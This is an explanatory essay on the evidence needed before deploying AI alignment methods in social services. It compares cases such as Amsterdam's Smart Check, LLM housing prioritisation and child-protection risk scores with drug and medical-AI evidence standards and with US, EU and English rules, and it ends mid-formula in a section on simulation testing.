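# What evidence should justify field deployment of alignment methods in social services

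## Alignment methods in social services and the claims made for them

Social services are the programmes through which governments and charities protect children from abuse and neglect, house homeless people, pay benefits, help unemployed people into work and care for older and disabled adults. Most have less help to give than people need, and much depends on caseworkers, the staff who handle individual cases and decide within the rules who gets what. Agencies now use AI systems in this work. AI alignment is the field that tries to make such systems do what the people responsible for them intend. An *alignment method* is a technique for doing this, and an *alignment claim* is a statement that a system does what those people intend when it is in use. An agency that uses a system on live cases relies on such claims, even if nobody has written them down. The evidence for them can range from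 a vendor's accuracy figure to a randomized trial.

### Where AI enters

Child protection agencies use AI mainly to score referrals. When someone reports a concern about a child, a predictive risk model estimates the probability of a future adverse event, and the agency uses that estimate to rank cases for workers' attention. Yoo, Watkins and colleagues (2026) report in *Building and Governing AI Systems* that the US Administration for Children and Families has committed $6 million to states that want to expand pilots of such models.

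Housing agencies have to decide who gets scarce housing. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that in January 2024 more than 75,000 people were living unsheltered in Los Angeles, while the housing system held 22,266 permanent units, most of them already occupied. The city's service providers give people seeking housing a 35-question survey, the VI-SPDAT, and convert the answers into a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. For years that score determined people's place in the queue. After evidence accumulated that White clients tended to score higher than others and that the survey missed much real vulnerability, the local homeless services authority began using the score only to determine eligibility. Researchers have proposed AI systems that would match people to housing instead.

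Language models have extended the use of AI in social services to writing and conversation. In England, social care staff use them to summarise case notes, translate, and search long case histories, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). Staff at Peterborough council built Hey Geraldine, an assistant that draws on the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist to answer colleagues' practical questions. Maryland has contracted with the AI company Anthropic for an assistant that will help residents apply for food assistance, Medicaid and cash benefits. It will also help caseworkers check documents in a programme where staff process more than 150,000 by hand each month.

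Many of these systems are *decision aids*, which give a worker a score, summary or suggestion but leave the decision to the worker. What happens to a client therefore depends on both the worker and the software.

### Four families of alignment method

Some methods learn a system's objective from stakeholders' stated preferences. A housing authority may want both to reach the most vulnerable people and to keep as many people as possible from returning to the street, but its officials can rarely say in advance how much of one goal they would give up for the other. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), policymakers compare candidate allocation policies, each described by its expected results, and an algorithm infers from their choices how much weight they place on each result. The Los Angeles application was a numerical case study on historical data. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM)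 for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from a written instruction, such as one to favour a disadvantaged group. A language model turns the instruction into a reward function, which is code that assigns points to outcomes. A simulation then shows which groups would gain under a policy trained on that code, and the language model picks the version that best fits the instruction and tries again. The method was tested only in simulation, in the setting of an Indian charity that decides which mothers get a call from a health worker.

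Such methods can only be as good as the preferences people manage to express. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), a paper on assigning pupils to schools, describes ranked lists as a "coarse, subjective, and incomplete representation of families' values and needs".

The usual alignment methods for language models are instructions, which are text the agency places before each request to state the task and its limits, and fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, such as case summaries corrected by experienced social workers. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions alone. The researchers described the homeless services of St. Louis to several language models, showed them the real questionnaire answers of two households at a time, asked which household should have priority, and built full rankings from the replies. The rankings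 varied between runs of the same model and between models, and they differed from those of the scoring systems the city used. The models' rankings also predicted caseworkers' actual allocations less well than the city's scores did, although those scores were poor predictors too. In a separate test on ten pairs of households, the models' choices resembled those of lay people. The study used 2025 models with a short prompt, and newer models may well be more consistent. Even if a model were perfectly consistent, the gap between agreeing with ordinary people and agreeing with the official priority rule would remain a question.

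Fairness constraints limit how differently a system may treat groups. Johnston and colleagues showed 13 Los Angeles policymakers a system that assigns each person to one of three queues (services only, short-term rental help, or permanent supportive housing). Its assignments maximize the expected number of people who leave homelessness, subject to a fairness constraint that the designer chooses. "Allocation parity" requires that racial groups receive housing at equal rates, and "outcome parity" requires that they leave homelessness at equal rates. A policy is very unlikely to achieve both, so the researchers showed the policymakers one version of the system for each.

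Amsterdam instead reweighted the training data for Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Among past applicants whose files had deserved investigation, the city gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals. It did the reverse among applicants whose files had been in order. A model trained on the reweighted data should be less likely to associate a migration background with error.

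Human review or override gives a person the final decision. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) requires a member of care staff to check any care plan that AI has helped to write, and notes that evidence for truly personalised AI care plans is "currently limited". *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, describes a process in which one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated, and a third made the decision. The city also trained staff against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

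### Six alignment claims

"The system is aligned" can mean at least six things. The table uses a housing-matching system to keep them apart.

| Claim | What it would mean for a housing-matching system |
|---|---|
| Aim: the system pursues the intended aim | Units go to the people whom the authority's policy puts first |
| Rules: it keeps to rules and avoids serious harm | Nobody gets a unit reserved for veterans by mistake, and nobody drops out of the queue through a data error |
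| Fairness: it treats groups fairly | Groups receive housing, or leave homelessness, at equal rates |
| Oversight: workers can and do correct it | Staff notice bad matches and change them |
| Outcome: people end up better off | More people still have a home two years later than would have had one without the system |
| Stability: all this lasts | The other five claims still hold next year, with new clients and a new software version |

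Evidence for one claim often doesn't support another, as Smart Check shows. The first version, which Amsterdam tried on recent applications with no consequences for the applicants, wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. After reweighting, the two rates were nearly equal. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology of a journalistic investigation with access to the model, confirms that result. This evidence supports the fairness claim by the measure the city had chosen and for the groups it had tried to help.

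In mid-2023 the city ran the reweighted model on all incoming applications, aiming to investigate fewer people and find a problem in more of those investigated. Investigations increased instead, and the share that found a problem barely changed, so the claim that the model would achieve its aim failed. The fairness result did not last either. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, the reverse of the original pattern. The staged human review was in place throughout. The city shelved the project that November.

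Part of the explanation is simply that the model's cut-off was probably too low, because more than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 percent of people. Lighthouse Reports found no equally simple explanation for the reversal of the bias. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures, but the broad result agrees with its internal reports.

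Whether the fairness claim is true also depends on how fairness is defined. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of all Dutch applicants, so by that measure it was biased against non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, the flag was wrong for 39.6 percent of the Dutch and 33.3 percent of the non-Dutch, which looks like bias against the Dutch. Amsterdam chose the first measure to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. When reweighting narrowed the gap on that measure, the gap on the second grew, and full-time parents, whom nobody had tried to protect, fared worse relative to other applicants.

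The aim claim also depends on whose aim it is. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop the experiment. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 percent and called the algorithm disproportionate, an objection that would have stood even if the pilot had met all of the city's targets.

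An agency can easily claim oversight by writing it into a procedure, but the procedure does not show whether workers correct the system, or whether they do so in the right cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from child welfare that caseworkers sometimes manipulate a model's inputs to get the result they want, because they see no other way to exercise judgment. These caseworkers are in a sense correcting the system, but a log of overrides would not record it.

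Vendors release software in versions and revise it continuously, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Yoo and colleagues point out that the tool a caseworker opens on a given day reflects decisions its developers are still making, and that one agency's needs are only one of many things a vendor considers in its plans.

### The basic concepts of causal evidence

The outcome claim and parts of the others are about cause and effect. Suppose a family gets a flat on a tool's recommendation and still lives there a year later. The tool's effect on that family is the difference between this result and the *counterfactual*, the result the same family would have had without the tool. Liu and colleagues write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the intervention and Y(0) for the outcome without it. We see only one of the two for each person, but a study can estimate the average effect over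 many people, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], by finding a comparison group whose results are a fair substitute for the missing ones.

*Confounding* occurs when something other than the tool makes the groups differ. If 80 percent of families stay housed in a district that uses the tool and 70 percent in a district that does not, the tool may account for the ten-point difference, or the first district may have lower rents. Statisticians can adjust for rents, which are recorded, but not for a caseworker's unrecorded impression of a client, which may influence both the help the client gets and the outcome. Random assignment addresses both problems by making the groups alike on average in recorded and unrecorded respects.

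The *intention-to-treat effect* is the effect of offering workers a tool, whether or not they use it. Suppose an agency offers a tool to 100 caseworkers with equal caseloads, and 30 use it. If the tool raises job placements among those 30 workers' clients by ten percentage points, the intention-to-treat effect is about three points across all clients, and that is the gain the agency gets from offering the tool. In one large pilot, researchers randomized caseworkers' access to software that recommended job programmes for unemployed people, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

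A *surrogate outcome* is an easily measured stand-in for the benefit that matters. A pilot in Swindon's adult social care found that an AI tool cut administrative time by 63 percent, and Hey Geraldine saved about 15 minutes per interaction. Both figures measure staff time, and whether residents got better care depends on what staff did with the hours saved. Surrogates can also be systematically biased. US health systems used a model that predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical need, and it looked accurate for both Black and White patients. But Black patients had cost less than White patients with the same needs because they had worse access to care, so the model understated how ill they were. The *AI Evidence Playbook* from J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized evaluation of social programmes, says that the engagement and performance data AI systems produce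 in abundance cannot alone show that anyone's life has improved.

Chance can also make the outcomes of two groups differ. Suppose a trial has 500 families in each arm, and 20 percent of the families without a tool become homeless again within a year, compared with 16 percent of those with it. The 95 percent *confidence interval* for this four-point difference, a range calculated by a procedure that captures the true effect in 95 of 100 repeated studies, runs from roughly one point worse to nine points better. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a slightly harmful tool to a very useful one.

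*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. This imaginary trial has about 38 percent power to detect a true difference of four points. Raising the power to the usual 80 percent would take about 1,450 families in each arm. Liu and colleagues expect effects in social settings to be small, so underpowered studies are likely in this field. A finding of "no significant effect" from such a study is weak evidence that a tool does nothing.

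*Internal validity* is the degree to which a study gets cause and effect right for the people and time it covered. Amsterdam's live pilot was weak in this respect because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' own screening, so the city had no current caseworker decisions to compare it with. *External validity* is how far a result holds elsewhere. A digital health programme did well in a pilot, and that result may have been correct for the pilot's patients, but the programme proved ineffective in a larger trial because the charity's few staff had more patients to deal with and reached each of them later.

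### The system and the method inside it

Suppose now that a good trial compares offices that use a fairness-constrained housing matcher with offices that use none, and that with the matcher five more people in every hundred stay housed. That is evidence about the whole system, AI against no AI. It is tempting to credit the alignment method, but the total effect has two parts:

Y(AI with method) − Y(no AI) = [Y(AI with method) − Y(AI without method)] + [Y(AI without method) − Y(no AI)]

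The first bracket is the effect of the method. The trial measured only the sum, so its result fits several explanations. The matcher alone might have kept seven more people housed, with the constraint reducing that number by two. The constraint might also have made no difference to anyone, or it might have produced the whole benefit because staff trusted the tool more.

Most field studies measure only a system's total effect, if they measure even that. J-PAL describes completed studies of AI in social programmes as still scarce, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that little evidence exists on how deployed public-sector systems behave inside the organizations that use them. Liu and colleagues describe a typical study from the courts, in which judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw defendants' risk scores only in randomly chosen cases over 30 months.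 Showing the score had a negligible effect on their decisions overall. Because the study compared having a score with having none, it cannot show whether a differently built score, or one with a fairness correction, would have changed anything.

Measuring a method's effect requires comparing the same system with and without it. Amsterdam compared its model before and after reweighting, and credibly showed that reweighting removed most of the nationality gap in a test without consequences for applicants. The live pilot ran only the reweighted version, so nobody can tell whether reweighting caused the reversed bias or whether it would have appeared anyway. A field trial could settle such a question with an ablation arm, a comparison group that gets the system without the method, but it would need a large sample. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so detecting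 the effect of a method responsible for half of a system's benefit takes about four times as many people as detecting the whole benefit.

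## Evidence rules for health interventions and for AI in social services

US drug regulators have long required a company that wants to sell a new pill combining two drugs to show that each drug contributes to the claimed effect, which normally means testing the combination against each drug alone. The official rules for AI in social services have no equivalent, so a vendor whose housing-matching system includes a fairness constraint does not have to show what the constraint does. The two fields also differ in who has to prove a benefit and who can refuse a product. Medical AI falls somewhere between them, because most of it reaches patients without the kind of trial a drug needs.

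### How a drug reaches patients

A drug company starts with laboratory and animal tests. In phase 1 it gives the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to learn what dose they tolerate. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients and looks for side effects and early signs of benefit. Phase 3 is the main test, usually a randomized controlled trial that compares the drug with a placebo or the usual treatment in as many as several thousand patients. An ethics committee has to approve each study before anyone enrols. In large trials an independent board watches the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early.

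The company then submits its data to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose own statisticians examine them. The company cannot sell the drug until the regulator approves it. Throughout the process, the company bears the burden of proof and can expose more people to the drug only as evidence accumulates.

Researchers also have to state in advance what they will measure, which is called *preregistration*. Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not entered in a public registry before the first patient enrolled, and a US law of 2007 requires registration of most drug and device trials. Without preregistration, researchers could choose their main outcome after seeing the results. If a treatment does nothing and a study measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one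 looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Researchers who choose afterwards will therefore usually find something to report. A registry entry lets readers check which outcome the researchers named beforehand.

Even drug approvals often fall short of this standard. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Downing et al., 2014) examined the new drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2012. About 37 percent of the approved uses rested on a single main trial. For 45 percent, all the main trials used a surrogate outcome, such as a laboratory value. But nearly nine in ten of the trials were randomized, and randomized evidence is still rare for AI in either field.

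### Reporting rules for medical AI

Medical journals ask authors to follow two general checklists, SPIRIT for trial protocols and CONSORT for trial reports. In 2020 an international group added AI items to both, 15 in SPIRIT-AI and 14 in CONSORT-AI. Authors should state which version of the algorithm they tested, how they selected the input data and handled poor or missing data, what skills users needed, and how the output contributed to decisions, and they should analyse the system's errors. New editions of the general checklists appeared in 2025, and researchers running AI trials use them together with the AI items.

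DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers the medical counterpart of a field pilot, the stage before a large trial when clinicians first use a decision aid on real patients at a small scale. Its 17 AI-specific items include how often users agreed with the system, how their use changed with experience, what malfunctions occurred, and what the developers changed during the study. An agency would need much the same information to support a claim that its caseworkers can and do correct a tool.

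None of these checklists sets a minimum level of evidence. A team can follow CONSORT-AI fully and report a trial in which the AI made no difference, or run no trial at all. Adoption has also been uneven. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (Martindale et al., 2024) checked 65 trials. The median trial satisfied 90 percent of the items, but only ten mentioned the guideline, and only three of the 52 journals involved explicitly endorsed or required it. The algorithm's version was among the details most often omitted, which is a serious problem when vendors keep revising their software.

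Medical AI can meet the standard of evidence for drugs when researchers set out to do so. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, as usual, or rated first by an AI system that sent only the high-risk images to two readers. The team published a planned safety analysis in 2023, after 80,000 women had taken part. Hernström and colleagues (2025) then reported that the AI group had 29 percent more detected cancers and 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists. Both results are surrogates, since screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm. The main outcome, the rate of cancers that appear between screening rounds, took two more years of follow-up and was no higher with AI.

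### The NICE tiers

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth paying for. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies*, which NICE revised in 2022 to cover AI better, sets out the evidence it expects according to a product's purpose. Tier A products save money or staff time and have no direct effect on patients' health. Tier B products help people communicate about their health, keep health diaries or live more healthily. Tier C products diagnose or treat a condition, or inform decisions about care.

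The framework has 21 standards, from design and safety to value for money, and products in higher tiers have to meet more of them. For a tier C product, the company has to show that the product is effective, with evidence from studies in settings relevant to the UK, and that the claimed benefits can be achieved in practice. NICE also expects the company to agree with the buyer on how they will later measure the product's performance. The framework is guidance for companies and buyers, so a hospital can legally buy a product with weaker evidence.

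Sorting by purpose would separate social-service tools that vendors often describe in the same words. A program that types up a social worker's notes resembles a tier A product. A model that ranks child protection referrals resembles tier C because it informs decisions about care, even if its vendor also calls it support for busy staff. The comparison has limits, because an error in typed notes can also affect a decision about a family.

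### What authorised AI devices have actually shown

Most AI medical devices in the United States never go through the equivalent of phase 3. The FDA clears them through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. For software that reads scans, the manufacturer can often do this by testing the software's accuracy on stored images whose correct readings are known.

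*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. According to the public documents, 505 of them (56 percent) had a clinical performance study and another 218 had none. Only 41 of the studies were *prospective*, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting data on new patients. Twelve were randomized, or about one for every 75 devices on the list. The FDA has added hundreds of devices since then.

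Other counts differ because researchers consult different documents and define validation differently. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found more prospective evidence, in 148 of 521 earlier authorisations. But only 22 of the 521 had a randomised trial, and 226 had no published clinical validation. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) found patient outcomes in the public summaries of three out of 691 devices.

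A comparison between health and social services can mislead. The average cleared AI medical device has, at best, good evidence of accuracy, and vendors of social-service AI usually offer evidence of accuracy too. Unlike those vendors, though, the device's manufacturer had to submit its evidence to an outside body that could refuse clearance.

### What AI-for-social-impact research rewards

Much of the research on AI for social services appears at computer science conferences, whose reviewers cannot keep a system out of use but strongly influence what researchers measure. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) examines the criteria of two conferences with special tracks for such work. AAAI reviewers give priority to papers whose systems are in use or close to it, and they also score the novelty of the approach. IJCAI's criteria include a contribution to state-of-the-art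 AI and collaboration with partners, with possible future deployment as an important merit. Papers that meet only some of these criteria do get accepted, but a new method in live use is the clearest way to score well on all of them.

Researchers have a conflict of interest with the charities or agencies they work with. An agency may need only sound advice on a standard model, or a simple scorecard that its own staff can maintain after the students leave. Studies that Wilder and Zhou cite found that predictions from a single variable sometimes perform about as well as complex models. But a researcher who needs a novel method has reason to steer the project away from these simpler options. Researchers can also count the paper as a success once the system is in use, whether or not anyone is better off. Wilder and Zhou warn that rewarding deployment alone encourages researchers to "toss ML models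 over the fence".

As a remedy, they want conferences to give credit for good applied work that introduces no new methods, and for methods designed for practical use that nobody has deployed yet. In return, they want papers that report a deployment to meet standards that already exist in medicine and economics.

The proposed rule for pilots limits what authors may claim. A pilot is small, and the team changes the system and the measurements as it learns, so it is useful for finding practical obstacles but measures effects poorly. Authors should therefore call the study a pilot and confine their main claims to whether deployment was feasible, what they learned and what they will change. If the main result is an effect on people's lives, the study needs to be designed as an experiment or a close substitute.

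Wilder and Zhou ask researchers running randomized trials to file a public plan before collecting data, listing the sample size, eligibility rules, outcomes and method of analysis. They say conferences should make authors declare whether they did so. This is milder than the rule at medical journals, because an unregistered trial could still be published with a warning to readers. It would still be a change, because the paper checklist of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, does not mention preregistration.

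The same plan should include a power calculation. Wilder and Zhou argue for this partly on ethical grounds, because a trial too small to detect any plausible effect takes up the time of staff and participants without producing informative results.

Researchers should also justify their choice of outcome measures. AI projects tend to measure what the software already records, such as whether a mother listened to a health message. Researchers who use such a measure should cite the evidence that connects it to health, and if that evidence is weak, they should consider paying to collect a better measure. In a housing service, they would need to explain why matching people to homes faster should lead to more of them staying housed, or follow up and ask people whether they still have a home.

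They also require authors to state in advance which groups they will compare, or which procedure they will use to search for differences, because checking many groups produces false alarms, just as checking many outcomes does. This matters more for fairness claims than for most others. Amsterdam's tests covered several characteristics, and with enough of them some gap will appear by chance. An unexpected gap can still be important, but a list made in advance shows which findings were planned and which need confirmation.

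Wilder and Zhou answer five objections. One is that such research belongs in the journals of health, social work or other applied fields. They reply that machine learning would lose a source of good problems, though they agree that a paper of interest only to the applied field should appear there. Another objection is that reviewers should treat these papers like any others, because a separate track lowers their standing. They respond that different kinds of contribution need different criteria. A third is that the impact statements conferences already require are enough. Wilder and Zhou consider those statements useful for work on methods, but they think a project that exists to help people should reflect that purpose throughout its design and evaluation.

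Another objection is that young researchers may do best for their careers by pursuing the deployed and novel projects that win recognition. Wilder and Zhou reply that people who promote their work by citing its high stakes take on a duty to those affected, and that incentives ought to change so that this duty conflicts less with their careers. The last objection is that separate communities for AI and health, or AI and ecology, might serve better than one general field. Wilder and Zhou welcome such communities but think that without a general field, they would not learn from one another.

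These replies are reasonable, but none of them addresses cost, which is likely to be an agency's first objection. A registered trial with adequate power and long follow-up can take years and cost more than the software, and a small charity may prefer a modest tool now. Wilder and Zhou accept that some partners will refuse randomization, and they recommend better non-randomized designs for those cases. Their standards would also bind only people who want to publish. A vendor that sells directly to a county has no reviewers, so any requirement has to come from the buyer or the law.

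### Evidence rules for social programmes without AI

Governments sometimes require evidence of benefit in social services. Under the US Family First Prevention Services Act of 2018, states can claim federal money for programmes that keep children out of foster care, such as parenting support, if a federal clearinghouse has rated the programme at least "promising". That rating requires at least one well-designed study with a comparison group and a favourable effect. The highest rating requires two such studies, and at least one must find an effect lasting a year or more after the programme ends.

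A state can still run an unrated programme at its own expense, and not all social programmes face such a test. But where it applies, the same agency may have to cite a controlled study to be reimbursed for a parenting course, yet need no such study for the model that ranks the families who might attend it.

### England

The Department for Education published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November 2026. The guidance covers children's and adults' social care and is mainly for local authorities. It is non-statutory and creates no new legal duties, but councils must still follow general law, such as data protection and equality law. The two departments describe the guidance as a foundation to which they will add.

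The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement said the guidance would give the sector a single national reference point, with principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. These principles cover how a council runs a system, not whether the system helps anyone. As evidence of benefit, the announcement cited time savings from individual councils. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children and families, said organisations "must take responsibility" for governing AI and supporting its use. In practice, that leaves each council to decide how much evidence it wants.

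In September, the Department of Health and Social Care published guidance for adult care providers that directs them, for sensor technology, to a case study crediting an AI lamp with cutting falls by 84 percent at one care home. This may be true, and the lamp may be a good purchase, but a reviewer of a tier C health product would want to know how many falls there had been and what happened over the same months in similar homes without the lamp.

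Providers have asked for clearer rules. *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reports on a survey of 26 care leaders by the charity Care England and its partners. Most of them used AI daily, and they named confusion about governance requirements as the greatest obstacle to adopting it successfully. Many had written their own policies. The survey was tiny and came before the November guidance, which may have answered some of their questions.

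### United States

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI in federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, was still in force in August 2026. The approach has survived a change of government. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both M-25-21 and its predecessor under President Biden to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The memorandum does not cover the systems that states, counties and cities own, although these governments run most American child protection and homeless services.

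OMB's requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that several uses in social services are high-impact, including deciding requests for critical federal benefits, determining access to public housing, checking continuing eligibility, and detecting fraud.

The agency must then follow seven minimum practices: test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, offer people a review or appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. If the agency cannot inspect a vendor's model, it can query the service and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. If a high-impact system does not comply, the agency must stop using it.

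The impact assessment comes closer to requiring proof of benefit than anything in the English or European rules. The agency must state the AI's expected benefit compared with its existing process, and support the statement with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis". This sets a comparator and requires the agency to name an outcome. But because the expected benefit is a forecast, an agency could comply with a reasoned estimate that caseworkers will process claims faster, without running a controlled study before or after deployment.

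An independent reviewer from the same agency must review the assessment. OMB considers reviewers independent if they did not take part in developing the system. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk, and that official can proceed despite them. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, confirm it every year and, where the law allows, publish a summary.

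OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency running the pilot should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out where possible. The exemption makes it easier to learn from a small trial. But it relaxes safeguards at the earliest stage, whereas in medicine the first people to receive a drug have an ethics committee and close supervision because nobody yet knows what the drug will do.

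Whether the rules apply often depends on whether AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the federal personnel office told agencies in August that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact. It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic supplies the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being subject to the safeguards. He noted that several agencies had reasoned the same way about their own systems.

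The case concerns hiring, but most AI in social services is also a decision aid, and the same reasoning would exempt much of it. Under OMB's own text, a system can count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. An agency that relies on the exemption assumes that its workers examine each recommendation independently. This is the oversight claim, and the agency can make it without evidence and so avoid having to collect any.

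### European Union

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The reason, according to Recital 58, is that people who apply for such help typically depend on it and are vulnerable in relation to the authority.

The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk has published examples that follow draft guidelines the Commission put out for consultation in 2026. Systems that rank applicants for social housing or divide limited hours of home care among older people are high-risk. A system that flags benefit applications for investigation is also high-risk, even though a case handler then takes over, because the flag can lead to delay or refusal. Amsterdam's Smart Check fits that description almost exactly. A chatbot that answers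 a case handler's legal questions about an individual's claim is also high-risk, since its answers influence the decision.

Tools for narrow tasks are exempt, such as translating an application, or summarising a conversation between a case handler and an applicant if the handler was present and can check the summary. A system that only decides which office should handle a claim is outside the category. The examples for public benefits do not include child protection risk scores, and it is doubtful whether ranking reports of abuse counts as evaluating someone's "eligibility" for a service.

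The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document its design and data, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Developers of benefit systems check their own compliance, with no outside assessor. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* also requires public bodies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment describes how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms could follow, how humans will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong. The public body then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results.

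These requirements can improve a system, since a city that has to name the groups at risk may notice a problem it would otherwise have found only on live cases. But a city could complete the whole Article 27 assessment for a system that helps no one, without having to assess whether applicants will be better off or whether the old process was worse. Notifying the authorities also does not mean asking their permission. They can restrict or withdraw a system when they find a risk or a breach.

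None of these duties applies yet. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and the date for Annex III systems is now 2 December 2027, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The delay is partly because the technical standards that should spell out the requirements are late. By October, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still preparing the rest. The ban on certain practices, including some forms of social scoring, has applied since February 2025.

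Existing systems get more time to comply. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring a system into line if it was in use before December 2027, unless they significantly change its design first. A benefits model that a city switches on today could therefore run for more than three years before the high-risk rules apply to it.

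The Act also regulates field tests of high-risk systems that are not yet on the market. Article 60 limits these tests to six months, with a possible extension. People must give free and informed consent before they take part (Article 61, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Six months is long enough to find errors and see whether staff use a tool, but too short to learn whether people still have a home after two years. To learn that, a developer would have to plan a longer follow-up or study the system after its release.

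### The four sets of rules compared

The table describes what the rules require before routine use. It names the country when the rules differ between countries. The European entries for social-service AI describe the duties scheduled to apply from December 2027.

| | Health drug | Health AI | Social programme | Social-service AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Placebo or usual treatment | For most US devices, a similar device already on sale | Usual services or another comparison group, if a US state wants federal prevention money | US federal agencies: the existing process, usually as a forecast. EU and England: no set comparator |
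| Outcome | Health, or a surrogate that the regulator accepts | Mostly accuracy | Results for children and families | US: expected benefit, which may be time or cost. EU: accuracy and risks to rights. England: no set outcome |
| Registration | Public registry, before the first patient enrols | The same for most trials, but few devices have one | Mostly voluntary | No general duty to preregister studies; the EU will register high-risk systems |
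| Independent review | Ethics committees and the regulator | The regulator or an outside assessor, for most devices that affect diagnosis or treatment | The clearinghouse, for federal prevention money | US: a reviewer inside the agency. EU: the developer assesses itself. England: up to the council |
| Who can refuse deployment | The regulator | The regulator; a hospital can also decline to buy | The funder can refuse money | The agency itself; EU authorities can also act against a system that breaks the rules |

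## Simulations, past records and benchmark tests before deployment

The US federal rules and the EU's AI Act both call for checks before a system goes into routine use. At that stage no client has dealt with the system, so developers test it on a simulated population, the records of past cases, or inputs written for the test. These tests cost little, put nobody at risk, and can be repeated for every new version. A bad result may be reason enough to stop, but a good result is harder to interpret because each of these substitutes leaves out some part of real use.

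### Simulating a stated priority

Simulation is the main evidence for methods that turn a health worker's written priority into a reward function. Most of this work concerns ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends pregnant women and new mothers weekly automated voice messages about health. The charity's health workers can phone only some of the women to encourage them to keep listening. In the simulation, a woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listened for more than 30 seconds. Her chance of being engaged the following week depends on whether she is engaged now and whether a health worker calls her. The reward function sets the points, and a program chooses whom to call so as to earn as many points as possible over time.

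By default, every engaged woman earns one point. For an instruction to favour older women, a person wrote the function 0.1s + 2s × (oldest age group), where s is 1 if the woman is engaged and 0 otherwise. An engaged woman in the oldest group then earns 2.1 points and any other engaged woman earns 0.1, so most calls go to older women as long as calls improve their engagement.

Behari and colleagues gave their Decision-Language Model 16 instructions and simulated the results using anonymised records of 7,668 mothers. They scored each policy by the points, R, that it earned under the function a person had written for the same instruction:

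score = (R − R_random) / (R_human − R_random)

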